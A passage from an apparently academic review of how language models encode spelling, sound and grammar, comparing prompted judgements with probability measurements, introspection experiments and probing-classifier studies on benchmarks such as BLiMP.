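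Kaushal and Mahowald suggested two ways in which models might learn spelling without seeing letters. First, some letters go with certain meanings or grammatical roles. Many English adverbs end in "ly", for example, so a token's use gives a clue to its spelling. Second, tokenisation is inconsistent, so the same word may be one token in one place and several in another, perhaps because of a capital letter or a typing error. If both versions appear in similar contexts, a model can learn that the single token corresponds to the smaller pieces.

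*Character Information in Language Models* (November 2026) distinguishes two kinds of letter information. One belongs to the word and is present whatever the prompt. The other appears in late layers when a question requires it, and is stronger in larger models. This would help explain why small models fail at spelling tasks even though their vectors contain the letters.

Correct answers can also be misleading. If a model first writes out the letters of "strawberry" one by one, each letter becomes a separate token in its input, and the model can count those tokens. It must still know how to spell the word, but it no longer has to count the letters directly from the vector for "strawberry". To test whether it can do that, a researcher has to make the model answer immediately.

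### Sound in models trained on text

Sound is even further from the input than spelling. English letters give some clues to pronunciation but can mislead. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) gives the example of "cough" and "dough", which look alike but do not rhyme.

Chinese offers a harder test, because characters do not spell out their pronunciation. In *Phonological Knowledge of Chinese Characters in Language Models* (2026), models had to tell a character with the right pronunciation from one with a different pronunciation. When the two differed in initial consonant, the rest of the syllable and tone, the Qwen2.5 base models were right 56 to 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. When only the tone differed, they scored 51 to 56 per cent, and even the 32-billion-parameter version was close to chance. The best model,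 from the DeepSeek-V4 series, reached 73 per cent. Models that reason in writing can do better at comparing sounds, but *Phun-Bench* (2026) found that they often do so by writing the words in pinyin, the Latin transcription of Chinese, and comparing the syllables piece by piece.

Many language models can write rhyming poems. Lindsey and colleagues found signs that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes, but did not examine how it encodes the sounds of words. A model could rhyme by using word pairs memorised from poems and rhyming dictionaries. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, suspected that models use information about sound that many English words share. They tested this by looking inside Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open-weight model.

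They began with a probing classifier that predicted which of 44 English speech sounds a word contains from the vector of its token. It was right for about 96 per cent of words, compared with 42 per cent when they trained it on random vectors. The classifier also provided a direction for each sound. To change a word's vowel, the researchers subtracted the direction for the old vowel from the word's vector and added the direction for the new one:

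new vector = old vector + c × (new vowel − old vowel)

They applied this to "leet" and asked the model for rhymes. As they increased c, the model's suggestions changed from words with the vowel of "leet" to words with the vowel of "let". This is hard to explain by memorised pairs, because the directions came from the whole vocabulary and not from rhymes for "leet". The control was imperfect, though, as small changes meant to replace the vowel of "store" with that of "let" produced words with the vowel of "leet".

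McLaughlin and colleagues then used activation patching to find the components that matter for rhyming. They ran the same prompt with "clean", which the model rhymed with "keen", and with "track", which it rhymed with "back", and copied activations between the runs. One attention head had the largest effect, averaging 0.48 on a scale where 1 is a complete change of answer. The next highest component scored 0.19. The head, which they called a phoneme mover head, attends to the word to be rhymed and promotes tokens that sound similar, including some in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese script.

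The model rhymed as before as long as this head or either of two similar heads was in place. When the researchers removed all three, it could no longer produce a rhyme as a single token. It then often tried to form one from two tokens, such as "l" and "ush" to rhyme with "plush", but not all of these attempts rhymed.

In 100 runs, they also checked by hand whether the tokens promoted by the main head sounded like the target rhyme. The tokens did in 80 runs, and in 55 of those the model had a correct rhyme among its top ten predictions. It had none in the 18 runs where the head promoted unsuitable tokens. Good output from the head therefore seems to be necessary but not sufficient for a rhyme.

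The search confirmed the inference from behaviour that Llama uses information about the sounds words have in common. It also showed where that information is and which head moves it. When the researchers plotted the directions for the vowels, they found an arrangement that no list of rhymes would have shown. It partly resembled the standard vowel chart, which reflects the position of the tongue in the mouth, but several vowels were in the wrong place.

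Other results suggest that this knowledge of sound is limited. *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models* (2026) also found such knowledge in models' activations but describes it as imperfect. It found that splitting words into single characters can make rhymes easier to detect. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* compared models with people who have aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. Patients and models made sound-based errors on different words, and no layer showed an increase in the relevant similarity. The paper concludes that models trained on text lack the network of similar-sounding words that people have. This is compatible with the findings on Llama, because a model could encode the sounds in a word without confusing words as people do.

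### Invented tokens and the choice between "a" and "an"

The Llama probe could have relied partly on spelling, since most English words are spelled roughly as they sound. Kim and Lee (2026) separated spelling from sound in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* by using the articles "a" and "an". The choice between them depends on the next word's first sound, not its first letter, so people write "an hour" and "a university". Kim and Lee trained a classifier on the vectors of words for which letter and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested it on the exceptions. A classifier that relied on the first letter would get every exception wrong, but theirs got 41 of 41 right for one model, 39 of 41 for another and 49 of 50 for a third.

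They then carried out a wug test with vectors instead of words. They generated 500 artificial token vectors that resembled those of real words and set the component along the classifier's direction to a chosen value, α. Each model had to translate a Chinese sentence containing the invented token into English, starting with "I saw". Chinese does not distinguish "a" from "an", so the sentence gave no clue to the right article. As α increased, the models shifted from "a" to "an". Only α had changed, and the models could not have memorised an article for a token that never occurred in their training.

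In ordinary text, a model must choose the article before it produces the next word. Kim and Lee found that late layers already contain a prediction of that word. Changing the prediction along the same direction reversed as many as 84 to 90 per cent of the choices, depending on the model. Experiments with similar choices in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French also showed clear effects.

This is stronger evidence of generalisation than an ordinary wug test, but it does not show whether the models use rules or analogy. An analogy model that compared words only along this direction would make the same choices. Kim and Lee use "rule-like" only to describe the models' behaviour and do not claim that the models contain a symbolic rule.

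It is also uncertain whether the direction represents a sound. Kim and Lee labelled the words by the article they take in Wikipedia, not by recordings or phonetic transcriptions, so the direction could just mark words that follow "an". When they asked the models directly whether the invented noun began with a vowel sound, moving along the direction had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the answers.

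## Asking the model about language

Kim and Lee's experiment with "a" and "an" suggests that a model's answers about language can differ from how it uses language. This matters because many commercial models return only text, so researchers who want to know which of two sentences a model prefers have to ask it. They call a question about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, a metalinguistic prompt.

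Some researchers would question the model directly even if they had its probabilities. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2025) argue in *Language in vivo vs. in silico* that an answer is linguistic behaviour, whereas a probability is only a number that people must interpret before drawing conclusions about grammar. Linguists have also asked people such questions for decades, so the same test works for both people and models.

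### What a question tests besides grammar

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is grammatical. To answer correctly, the model has to treat the words as a sentence to judge rather than a statement about keys, connect "grammatical" with agreement rather than truth or style, and report the result in the requested form. Wang and colleagues note that researchers who use such prompts assume the model can do all this. A model that gets agreement right in its own sentences could still fail at any of these steps.

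Linguists who ask speakers for judgements often tell them to go by how they use the language and to ignore what counts as correct at school. Most adults can follow that instruction, but researchers can't assume that a language model can.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, use the same example to explain how prompting a model differs from measuring its probabilities directly. In the direct test, a researcher measures the probabilities of "is" and "are" immediately after "The keys to the cabinet". In the prompted test, the researcher can quote those words, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after the question. A model that answered perfectly would give the same probabilities in both tests, but nothing guarantees that a model will do so.

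### Four comparisons of prompts and probabilities

Hu and Levy measured how much the two methods' results differ. They tested three versions of Google's Flan-T5, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series.

| Experiment | Items | Direct measurement | Question in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Predict the last word | 384 simple statements, 222 news items | Probability of the real last word | Which word comes next? |
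| 2. Choose between two words | 395 pairs | "Arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the" | Which of these two words comes next? |
| 3a. Judge one sentence | 735 minimal pairs | Probabilities of both sentences | Is this a good English sentence? |
| 3b. Compare two sentences | The same 735 pairs | Probabilities of both sentences | Which sentence is better? |

Each experiment used three prompts. In the simplest prompt of the first experiment, the unfinished sentence came last, so the model could just continue it. In the most complex prompt, another question and the word "Answer" came between the sentence and the model's reply.

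The direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words better with one of the prompts. The correlation between the two methods generally weakened as the task and the wording moved further from predicting the next word. Models that did better than chance gave better answers when they saw both sentences of a pair.

Experiment 3a favours the direct method, because that method compares two sentences while the prompt shows the model only one. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for the grammatical sentence and 0.7 for the ungrammatical one. It accepts both, so it scores 50 per cent, the same as guessing, even though "yes" is more likely for the grammatical one. The low score comes from the model's threshold for answering "yes". String probability has a similar problem, since no single threshold separates good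 sentences from bad ones. Experiment 3b is fairer, and the direct method generally did best there too.

The advantage did not fully extend to Chinese. In a small trial with one GPT-3.5 model, the direct method chose the right sentence in 60 per cent of pairs, while prompts that showed both sentences reached 80 per cent. Hu and Levy suggest that a model optimised for English may have benefited from the extra Chinese text in the prompt.

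They conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt does not prove that a model lacks a piece of grammar. They compare this to the linguists' distinction between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. They propose that string probabilities reflect a model's competence, while its answers are performance. But they tested no chat models, and none of their prompts included worked examples, which might have brought the two methods' results closer together.

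### Eighty sentences and a yes-bias

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) began the best-known dispute about such questions with *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*. They tested eight grammatical phenomena with ten sentences each, half of them ungrammatical. They asked three OpenAI models ten times whether each sentence was grammatically correct in English, and collected 2,400 answers. Eighty English speakers judged the same sentences, ten people for each phenomenon.

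The models were right 57 per cent of the time. They said "yes" to about three quarters of the questions, although only half the sentences were grammatical. Because of that even split, a model's accuracy and its overall share of "yes" answers determine how often it accepted each kind of sentence:

| Model | Accuracy | All "yes" answers | "Yes" to grammatical sentences | "Yes" to ungrammatical sentences |
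|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% | 51.0% |
| davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 94.7% | 83.5% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82.0% | 68.0% |

Every model accepted grammatical sentences more often than ungrammatical ones, by 11 to 18 percentage points (last two columns). This suggests that the models are weakly sensitive to the errors, although Dentella and colleagues infer that they are not sensitive to them. The only ungrammatical sentences that the models rejected more often than chance were those like "The key to the cabinets are on the table".

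The models also changed their answers when a question was repeated, with an estimated likelihood of 18 to 26 per cent each time. People were more consistent, at least on ungrammatical sentences, and became more so with repetition, whereas the models did not.

Some of this instability comes from how the models produce text. At their default settings, they choose words partly at random. If a model says "yes" with probability p each time, two successive answers will differ with probability

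p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

With p at 0.87, this comes to about 23 per cent, so a fixed leaning towards "yes" would produce as much instability as the researchers found. They reply that randomness should affect how a model words its answer, not whether it answers yes or no. That is reasonable to expect of a system that people consult about grammar, but the instability is still poor evidence that the model has no consistent preference.

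Randomness does not explain the low accuracy. When Dentella and colleagues counted only each model's more frequent answer to a sentence, the share of "yes" answers rose from 75 to 85 per cent.

They also anticipated the objection that the models may not have understood the question. They reply that the models gave no error messages, but a model can misunderstand a question without reporting an error. Their better reply is that if defenders of the models may dismiss any failed test as unsuitable, nobody could refute the claim that models have human-like language. The defenders therefore need another test that a model could fail.

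### The same sentences with probabilities

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, proposed minimal pairs as that test. They paired each of the 80 sentences with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, then compared the probabilities that davinci-002 and davinci-003 assigned to the two sentences. The models were right on all or nearly all pairs, except those testing centre embedding, the kind of nesting in Katzir's sentence about the mouse, the cat and the dog. People had also done badly on those sentences, with 47.1 per cent accuracy.

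The probabilities also predicted people's judgements. The less surprising a sentence was compared with its partner, the more people had accepted it, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two models. These correlations may partly reflect only that people and models both separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, so they don't prove agreement on finer differences.

Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. Forty-three per cent of participants accepted sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study counted as ungrammatical. Other supposedly ungrammatical sentences used "themselves" for one person, which is normal for some speakers.

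They then repeated the questions with the wording people had seen, which asked for C if the sentence was correct and N if it was not. The yes-bias disappeared in every model except davinci-002. The two davinci models still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the human participants, even by the original answer key. The change in wording therefore removed davinci-003's bias, but its accuracy remained low.

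Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that fewer than half of the sentences in the new analysis came from their study. They also demanded a threshold on surprisal. The best possible threshold classified only 60 per cent of single sentences correctly for davinci-002 and 58 per cent for davinci-003, almost the same accuracy as the models' answers, but the theory of messages and errors predicts that a threshold will perform poorly.

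Leivada and colleagues also object to the scoring, because Hu and colleagues counted one model's reply, "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", as a correct C. That decision is hard to defend, but Leivada and colleagues do not report how many such replies there were, so its effect on the scores is unclear. Millière, reviewing the dispute, thinks the original negative results "should be strongly qualified".

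In September 2023 the original team put the questions to two larger models, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, using four phenomena on which earlier OpenAI models had done poorly. GPT-4 was right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for people. It accepted 93.5 per cent of the grammatical sentences, so it must have rejected about two thirds of the ungrammatical ones. It did better than people only on the grammatical sentences. It also changed its answer slightly more often than they did, in 12.5 per cent of repetitions compared with 9.6 per cent. Dentella and colleagues point out that their test sentences were already public, so they may have been in GPT-4's training data.

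Even so, this result weakens the explanation they had given in 2023. They had attributed the failure to the models' reliance on probability, which Chomsky had argued cannot define grammaticality. GPT-4 also computes word probabilities, yet it rejected most of the ungrammatical sentences. The earlier results are good evidence that three models from 2022 and early 2023 judged grammar poorly when asked, but much weaker evidence about what those models had learned about sentences.

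### Whether a model's answers reflect its own probabilities

A person can tell that they are hungry without observing their own behaviour, while everyone else has to go by outward signs. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to explain privileged access, a way of knowing one's own states that others lack. Linguists who ask speakers for judgements of grammar assume that speakers have something like it. If models had it too, their answers would be direct evidence of their internal grammar.

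Correct answers alone can't establish this. The same paper describes a case where models had to infer their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is. Another model that saw only the prompt and the resulting text did just as well, so the task didn't require access to the model's internal state. For grammar, a model might answer correctly because its training data included the rule that "keys" takes a plural verb, regardless of the probabilities it assigns to "is" and "are".

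Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore tested whether a model's answers match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model. They used 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some were very similar, such as versions of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers at the start of training.

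The materials were 1,048 minimal pairs from BLiMP and the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. For each pair of sentences, S1 and S2, the researchers calculated two preferences:

direct preference = log P(S1) − log P(S2)

prompted preference = average over both orders of [log P(answer that picks S1) − log P(answer that picks S2)]

Averaging over both orders removes any general bias towards the answer "1" or "2". Suppose a model favours "1" by 2 units regardless of the sentences, and S1 by 0.5. The difference is 2.5 with S1 first and −1.5 with S1 second, so the average is 0.5, which is the preference for S1 with the bias removed. For prompts that asked about one sentence at a time, the researchers compared the separate answers.

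Models generally did well by both methods, but the pairs they got wrong often differed between the two. Agreement beyond chance was about 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. For example, if a model got 85 per cent of the pairs right by each method, the two sets of results would match on 74.5 per cent of pairs by chance, and a value of 0.25 would mean that they matched on about 81 per cent.

To test for privileged access, Song and colleagues kept the 294 pairs on which the models differed enough for a model's own preferences to show. They correlated each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. A model's answers correlated more strongly with the probabilities of similar models than with those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own probabilities only about as well as those of a nearly identical model. No correlation exceeded 0.25.

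In a second experiment, the researchers asked models which of two words better continued a text. Some of the texts were nonsense or random words, so there was no right answer for all the models to agree on. A model with access to its own preferences should have had an advantage on those texts, but the researchers again found none.

The study also suggests that prompts do not always underestimate models. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when judged by the probabilities they assigned, but larger models did better when asked. A large model's correct answer may therefore be good evidence that it has information about a rule, without being evidence about the probabilities it uses when it writes.

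Earlier work had been more encouraging. Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour, and these models did so better than other models trained on the same facts about them. Song and colleagues reply that similarity between models might explain the advantage, because a model is more similar to itself than to any other. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) interprets their results as showing that similarity explains most of the advantage on questions about language. Van Duijn and colleagues call the evidence on privileged access mixed.

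### Injected concepts

The strongest evidence for introspection comes from changing a model's activations and asking whether it notices. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried this on Anthropic's Claude models. To obtain a vector for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded the activations for the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words:

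concept vector = activations for "bread" − average activations for other words

Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one, while adding the vector to the model's running vectors. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named it correctly in about 20 per cent of trials. A trial counted only if the model reported the thought before mentioning the concept, so that it could not infer the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one. The injections also did not make the model say "yes" to unrelated questions.

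In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B detected 53.9 per cent of injections but named the concept in at most 13.9 per cent. For Llama 3.1 405B, the figures were 31.7 and 12.9 per cent. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it answered "apple" three times out of four. The models' wrong answers did not resemble the injected concepts, as they should have if the models had detected the content.

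In a further experiment, the researchers made each model say the concept word before asking it about injections. At every layer, this raised the rate of correct naming more than the rate of detection. They conclude that the models can detect something unusual in their processing without reliably identifying what it is.

Control questions give reason for some caution about Qwen's reports of injected thoughts. With injections at many layers, Qwen said that another model had received an injected thought as often as it said that it had received one itself. At a better layer, it still claimed in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. It said "yes" more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so the effect did not vanish, but some of its "yes" answers have nothing to do with introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) adds that a correct report may not involve any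 representation of the model's own state, because simpler processes can produce the same words.

These findings are compatible with the negative result on grammar. Differences between models can't fully explain the contrast, since Llama 3.1 405B appears in both open-model studies. Macar reports that base models, which have only learned to predict text, can't detect injections, and that the ability emerges in later training. But Song and colleagues included many models that had gone through this later training.

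A more likely explanation is that the tasks demand different information. To notice an injection, the model needs only a signal that something is wrong, but to report a preference between two sentences, it must tell which one it assigns the higher probability, sometimes when they differ by only a few bits. It would have to combine the surprisals of many earlier tokens, and such a signal would not help it do that.

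The tests also differ in what an outsider can know. Nobody can tell from the prompt whether Lindsey has injected the concept of bread, so a correct report has to depend on the model's activations. But any competent model can read two sentences and estimate which one another model will prefer. A model's answers about its own preferences can therefore reveal little private information, and an ability that works one time in five under a strong disturbance might not show up at all.

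### Trees for an ambiguous sentence

Some researchers ask models to analyse sentences, not only to judge whether they are acceptable. Beguš, Dąbkowski and Rhodes (2023), in *Large linguistic models*, call this approach "behavioral interpretability" because it examines a model's grasp of structure through explicit questions rather than its activations. The 2025 version of their study tests GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 405B and OpenAI's o1, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers.

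They wrote 120 new items, 30 for each of four tasks, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. The tasks had ten parts in all. Three graduate students in linguistics marked every answer right or wrong, and the majority decided.

In the first task, the models had to classify a sentence as ambiguous or not and draw a tree for each meaning. "Eliza wanted her cast out" can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed, where "her cast" is a phrase, or that she wanted some woman expelled, where "cast out" belongs together. o1's trees showed this difference, though some of their labels were unusual. GPT-4 and Llama also classified the sentence as ambiguous, but neither mentioned the plaster cast.

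The second task concerned recursion, where a phrase sits inside another of the same type, as in "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented". The models had to identify the recursion, name its type, draw a tree and add another layer. In the third task, they had to draw trees that marked where a displaced word belongs. In "When do you think she will arrive?", for example, "when" belongs after "arrive". This position is the gap in a filler-gap dependency, and linguists who draw such trees call it a trace.

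| Task | Part | o1 | The three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Recognise it | nearly all correct | nearly all correct |
| Ambiguity | Draw the trees | 63% | 33% or less |
| Recursion | Recognise it | 90% | 100% |
| Recursion | Name its type | 53% to 100% | 53% to 100% |
| Recursion | Add a layer | 53% to 100% | 53% to 100% |
| Recursion | Draw the tree | 87% | about 36% |
| Movement | Draw the tree | 93% | 20% to 27% |
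| Sound rules | Identify the sounds that change | about 68% | about 68% (GPT-4 and Llama) |
| Sound rules | Identify what they change into | about 68% | about 68% (GPT-4 and Llama) |
| Sound rules | Identify where they change | 63% | below 14% |

The high scores for recognising ambiguity and recursion are weak evidence of either ability. Every sentence in the ambiguity task was ambiguous and every sentence in the recursion task was recursive, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 per cent. The 2023 study of grammaticality had already found a bias towards answering "yes", which makes the lack of counterexamples a serious gap in the design. The trees are much better evidence, because a model cannot draw them correctly just by answering "yes".

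For the fourth task, the researchers invented 30 small languages of 40 words each and asked the models for the sound rule in each. One list included "affo", "pozzija" and "amessi". In that language, consonants such as f, z and s double between vowels. o1's answer was correct. Llama's answer was that they double before any vowel, which is wrong because the list also contained "hao", with a single h. GPT-4's answer was that they double before unstressed vowels, although the list did not mark stress.

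The models did fairly well at identifying what changed, which may be because the prompt had already named the sounds to look at. Working out where the change happens was harder, and o1 did so in 19 of the 30 languages. Some of the rules are rare or unnatural in real languages, so neither memorised words nor familiar rules can easily explain its success. The researchers put spaces between the letters so that each was more likely to be a separate token, because a pilot study had shown that this helped.

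*Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) describes IOLBENCH, a related 2025 benchmark that uses puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad. The models tested on it struggled when they had to work out explicit rules, especially without prior knowledge of the language.

Beguš and colleagues suspect that o1 did better because it could break a problem into steps and use the output of earlier steps in later ones. This seems plausible, but they did not test o1 without its written reasoning, and o1 differs from the other models in other ways. Its success still counts against Katzir's claim that more time cannot help a language model. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't show the limits of current models.

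### From analysing a sentence to producing one

Beguš and colleagues suggest that asking a model for an analysis might show whether it has access to linguistic structure that informs its ordinary output. There is some support for the idea that an analysis can show access to structure. The sentence about Eliza was new, so o1 must have had some way of working out both of its structures. This does not show whether a model relies on such an analysis when it writes.

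Models can produce good sentences without being able to analyse them. Marvin and Linzen's LSTM usually chose the right verb in simple sentences but could not answer questions. In the recursion task, too, the three older models drew correct trees for about 36 per cent of the sentences but added a correct layer to at least 53 per cent. Each must therefore have extended at least 17 per cent of the sentences, or about five of the 30, without having drawn a correct tree.

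However, a wrong tree doesn't prove that the model lacked the structure, because the models had to write the trees in the code of a typesetting program and follow one particular theory of syntax. For the sentence about Eliza, GPT-4 correctly explained in words the reading in which someone is expelled, then drew a tree too confused to interpret.

A correct tree also doesn't show that the model uses the same structure when it writes. The model may have learned from textbooks how to draw trees step by step, while its choice of the next word depends on something else. Song and colleagues' results make this a real possibility, because a model's answers about grammar agreed only weakly with its probabilities, even when both were usually right.

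Researchers could test whether a model uses the same analysis to continue sentences and to draw their syntax trees by comparing its errors on the two tasks. Suppose a model reads "Eliza wanted her cast out because it" and gives a high probability to "itched", which fits only if "cast" means a plaster cast. If the model uses one analysis for both tasks, it should also be able to draw the tree for that reading, and it should make errors on the same sentences in both tasks. A match would still be weak evidence, because long or unusual sentences could cause errors in two separate processes.

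*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* proposes the stricter criterion that a model's decision and its report about it should share part of the same computation. For syntax, a researcher could change the activations that determine which tree the model draws and check whether its continuation of the sentence changes too. Kim and Lee's experiment on sounds came close to such a test, and its result was largely negative. Outsiders cannot run this kind of test on o1, which drew the best trees, because its weights are private.

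## Comparing test results with what is found inside the model

Researchers can score an open-weight model on a grammar test and read its activations on the same sentences. If good scores come from a representation of grammar, they should be related to what is found in the activations. Three groups checked this with probing classifiers in 2025 and 2026, and their conclusions seem at first to conflict. Other researchers changed the activations to find out which parts of a model produce the right answers.

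### Parse trees and test scores

In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked whether models whose activations yield better parse trees also score better on BLiMP, the benchmark with 67 sets of minimal pairs. They tested 32 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and several models that use the text on both sides of a word.

The researchers trained three kinds of probe on parsed newspaper sentences and applied them to the grammatical sentences in BLiMP. The first was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, which predicts how many links separate each pair of words in the parse tree. Joining the words that the probe places closest together gives a predicted tree, and the probe's score is the share of the real links that this tree contains. The second, a variant of the first, could only rotate and stretch the activations. The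 third predicted which word each word depends on. Because a probe can learn which words usually go together, the researchers subtracted each word's initial vector from its later ones to make the probes rely more on what the model had computed from the context.

They then fitted a straight line through the results for the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error

For the structural probe, the slope β₁ was 0.133, so a model that got ten percentage points more of the links right would be expected to score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The p-value was 0.117, meaning chance alone would produce a slope at least this far from zero about 12 per cent of the time. The adjusted R-squared was 0.049, so the probe scores accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in BLiMP accuracy.

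| Probe | All of BLiMP: slope | p | Adjusted R² | Subject-verb agreement: slope | p | Filler-gap dependencies: slope | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 | −0.108 | 1.0 | −0.028 | 1.0 |
| Structural, rotation only | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 | −0.119 | 1.0 | −0.100 | 1.0 |
| Which word each word depends on | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 | −0.205 | 1.0 | −0.125 | 1.0 |

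The p-values for single phenomena reach 1 because they include a correction for the number of tests. One would most expect agreement and filler-gap dependencies to depend on sentence structure, but the probes predicted nothing about them.

The one exception was agreement between a pronoun and its antecedent, as in "The cats licked themselves", where both structural probes predicted the scores (p = 0.019 and 0.002). For such cases, Agarwal and colleagues had prepared a control probe that predicts how far apart two words of the same part of speech are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignores context. The control probe's success should depend on the general quality of a model's activations, not on syntax. Yet it significantly predicted the scores on irregular word forms, so one significant correlation is poor evidence that parse trees explain a test score.

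The researchers also checked whether the structural probe had found the critical link, such as the one between subject and verb, in each sentence of four of the hardest sets, two on agreement and two on filler-gap dependencies. In three of the four sets, the probe and the model succeeded or failed together in only 40 to 60 per cent of cases for most models. Unrelated results would match about as often. For example, if the probe found the link in 60 per cent of sentences and the model chose correctly in 70 per cent, the two would match by chance in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54 per cent.

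Agarwal and colleagues conclude that this kind of probing does not predict test performance at all, but 32 models are too few to establish that. The published slope and p-value imply a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.30, so the data are also compatible with a real relationship in which models with ten more points of tree accuracy score, on average, three points higher on BLiMP.

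A weak relationship should not be very surprising, because "The keys to the cabinet are" and "The keys to the cabinet is" have the same parse tree. The tree shows that the verb depends on "keys", but not that "keys" is plural or which form the verb should take. A model could encode the tree perfectly but lose the subject's number before predicting the verb. It could also find the subject through a marker that an attention head attends to, as Solinsky and Pakhomov described in Pythia-70M, without encoding the distances between all the words. The study therefore counts against inferring from a good BLiMP score that a model contains a readable parse tree, but not against inferring that it contains information about the subject's number.

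### Reading grammaticality from the activations

Wang and colleagues trained a probe, a linear classifier, to separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. Deletion might turn "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" into "The keys cabinet are the table". The probe's input was the model's activations at the last token, usually the full stop. People rarely make errors of this kind, so a probe that also worked on BLiMP would need to have learned something more general.

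In six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the probe gave the grammatical sentence of a BLiMP pair the higher score in 80 to 88 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The average log probability per token was higher for the grammatical sentence in 75 to 80 per cent. The probe's advantage was larger on single sentences, where its AUC was 0.71 to 0.79, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for probability (0.5 means no separation). This partly answers Leivada and colleagues, who had objected that probability cannot classify single sentences.

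The results for individual phenomena varied a good deal. The table gives the range over the six models.

| BLiMP phenomenon | Pairs correct by probability | Pairs correct by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 79–88% | 88–97% |
| Words such as "any" and "ever" | 67–72% | 80–91% |
| Filler-gap dependencies | 67–78% | 76–87% |
| Islands | 64–72% | 70–80% |
| Agreement of pronouns | 98–99% | 90–98% |
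| Ellipsis (omitted words) | 82–89% | 71–78% |

Some of these differences may come from averaging surprisal over tokens, which can reverse the result for a pair whose sentences differ in length. If the grammatical sentence has 33 bits of surprisal over nine tokens and the ungrammatical one 36 bits over ten, the grammatical sentence is more probable, but its average surprisal is higher (3.67 bits against 3.60). Wang and colleagues report that the average did better than the total overall, so they compared the probe with the stronger of the two measures, but the total might have done better on some sets.

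A probe might also have learned to detect anything odd, so the researchers tested it on pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which are both grammatical but not equally plausible. The probe was clearly worse than probability at picking the more plausible sentence, as a measure of grammar should be. Its scores on BLiMP correlated with log probability at only 0.23 to 0.31. The two measures are not entirely separate, however, because another probe could predict a sentence's average log probability from the same kind of activations fairly well (R² of 0.51 to 0.68).

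The probe was trained only on damaged English, but it also outperformed probability on most tests in other languages. With Gemma-2-9B, its AUC was 0.83 for Swedish and 0.65 for Russian, compared with 0.66 and 0.47 for probability. The exception was Dutch minimal pairs, on which probability did better by 2 to 9 percentage points in all four models tested, although the probe was slightly better on the same sentences taken singly. A possible reason, based on Hu and colleagues' theory, is that pairing sentences cancels out the effect of their shared message, which removes the main weakness of probability but helps the probe much less.

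### A simpler probe and a larger set of models

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They averaged the activations for grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and took the difference:

θ = average for grammatical sentences − average for ungrammatical sentences

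The probe classifies a sentence as grammatical if its activations x, measured from the overall average, satisfy θ·x > 0. For example, if θ is (1, 0.4) and x is (0.3, −0.5), then θ·x = 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the sentence is classified as grammatical. Only the two averages are fitted, so the probe has little capacity to learn the task by itself.

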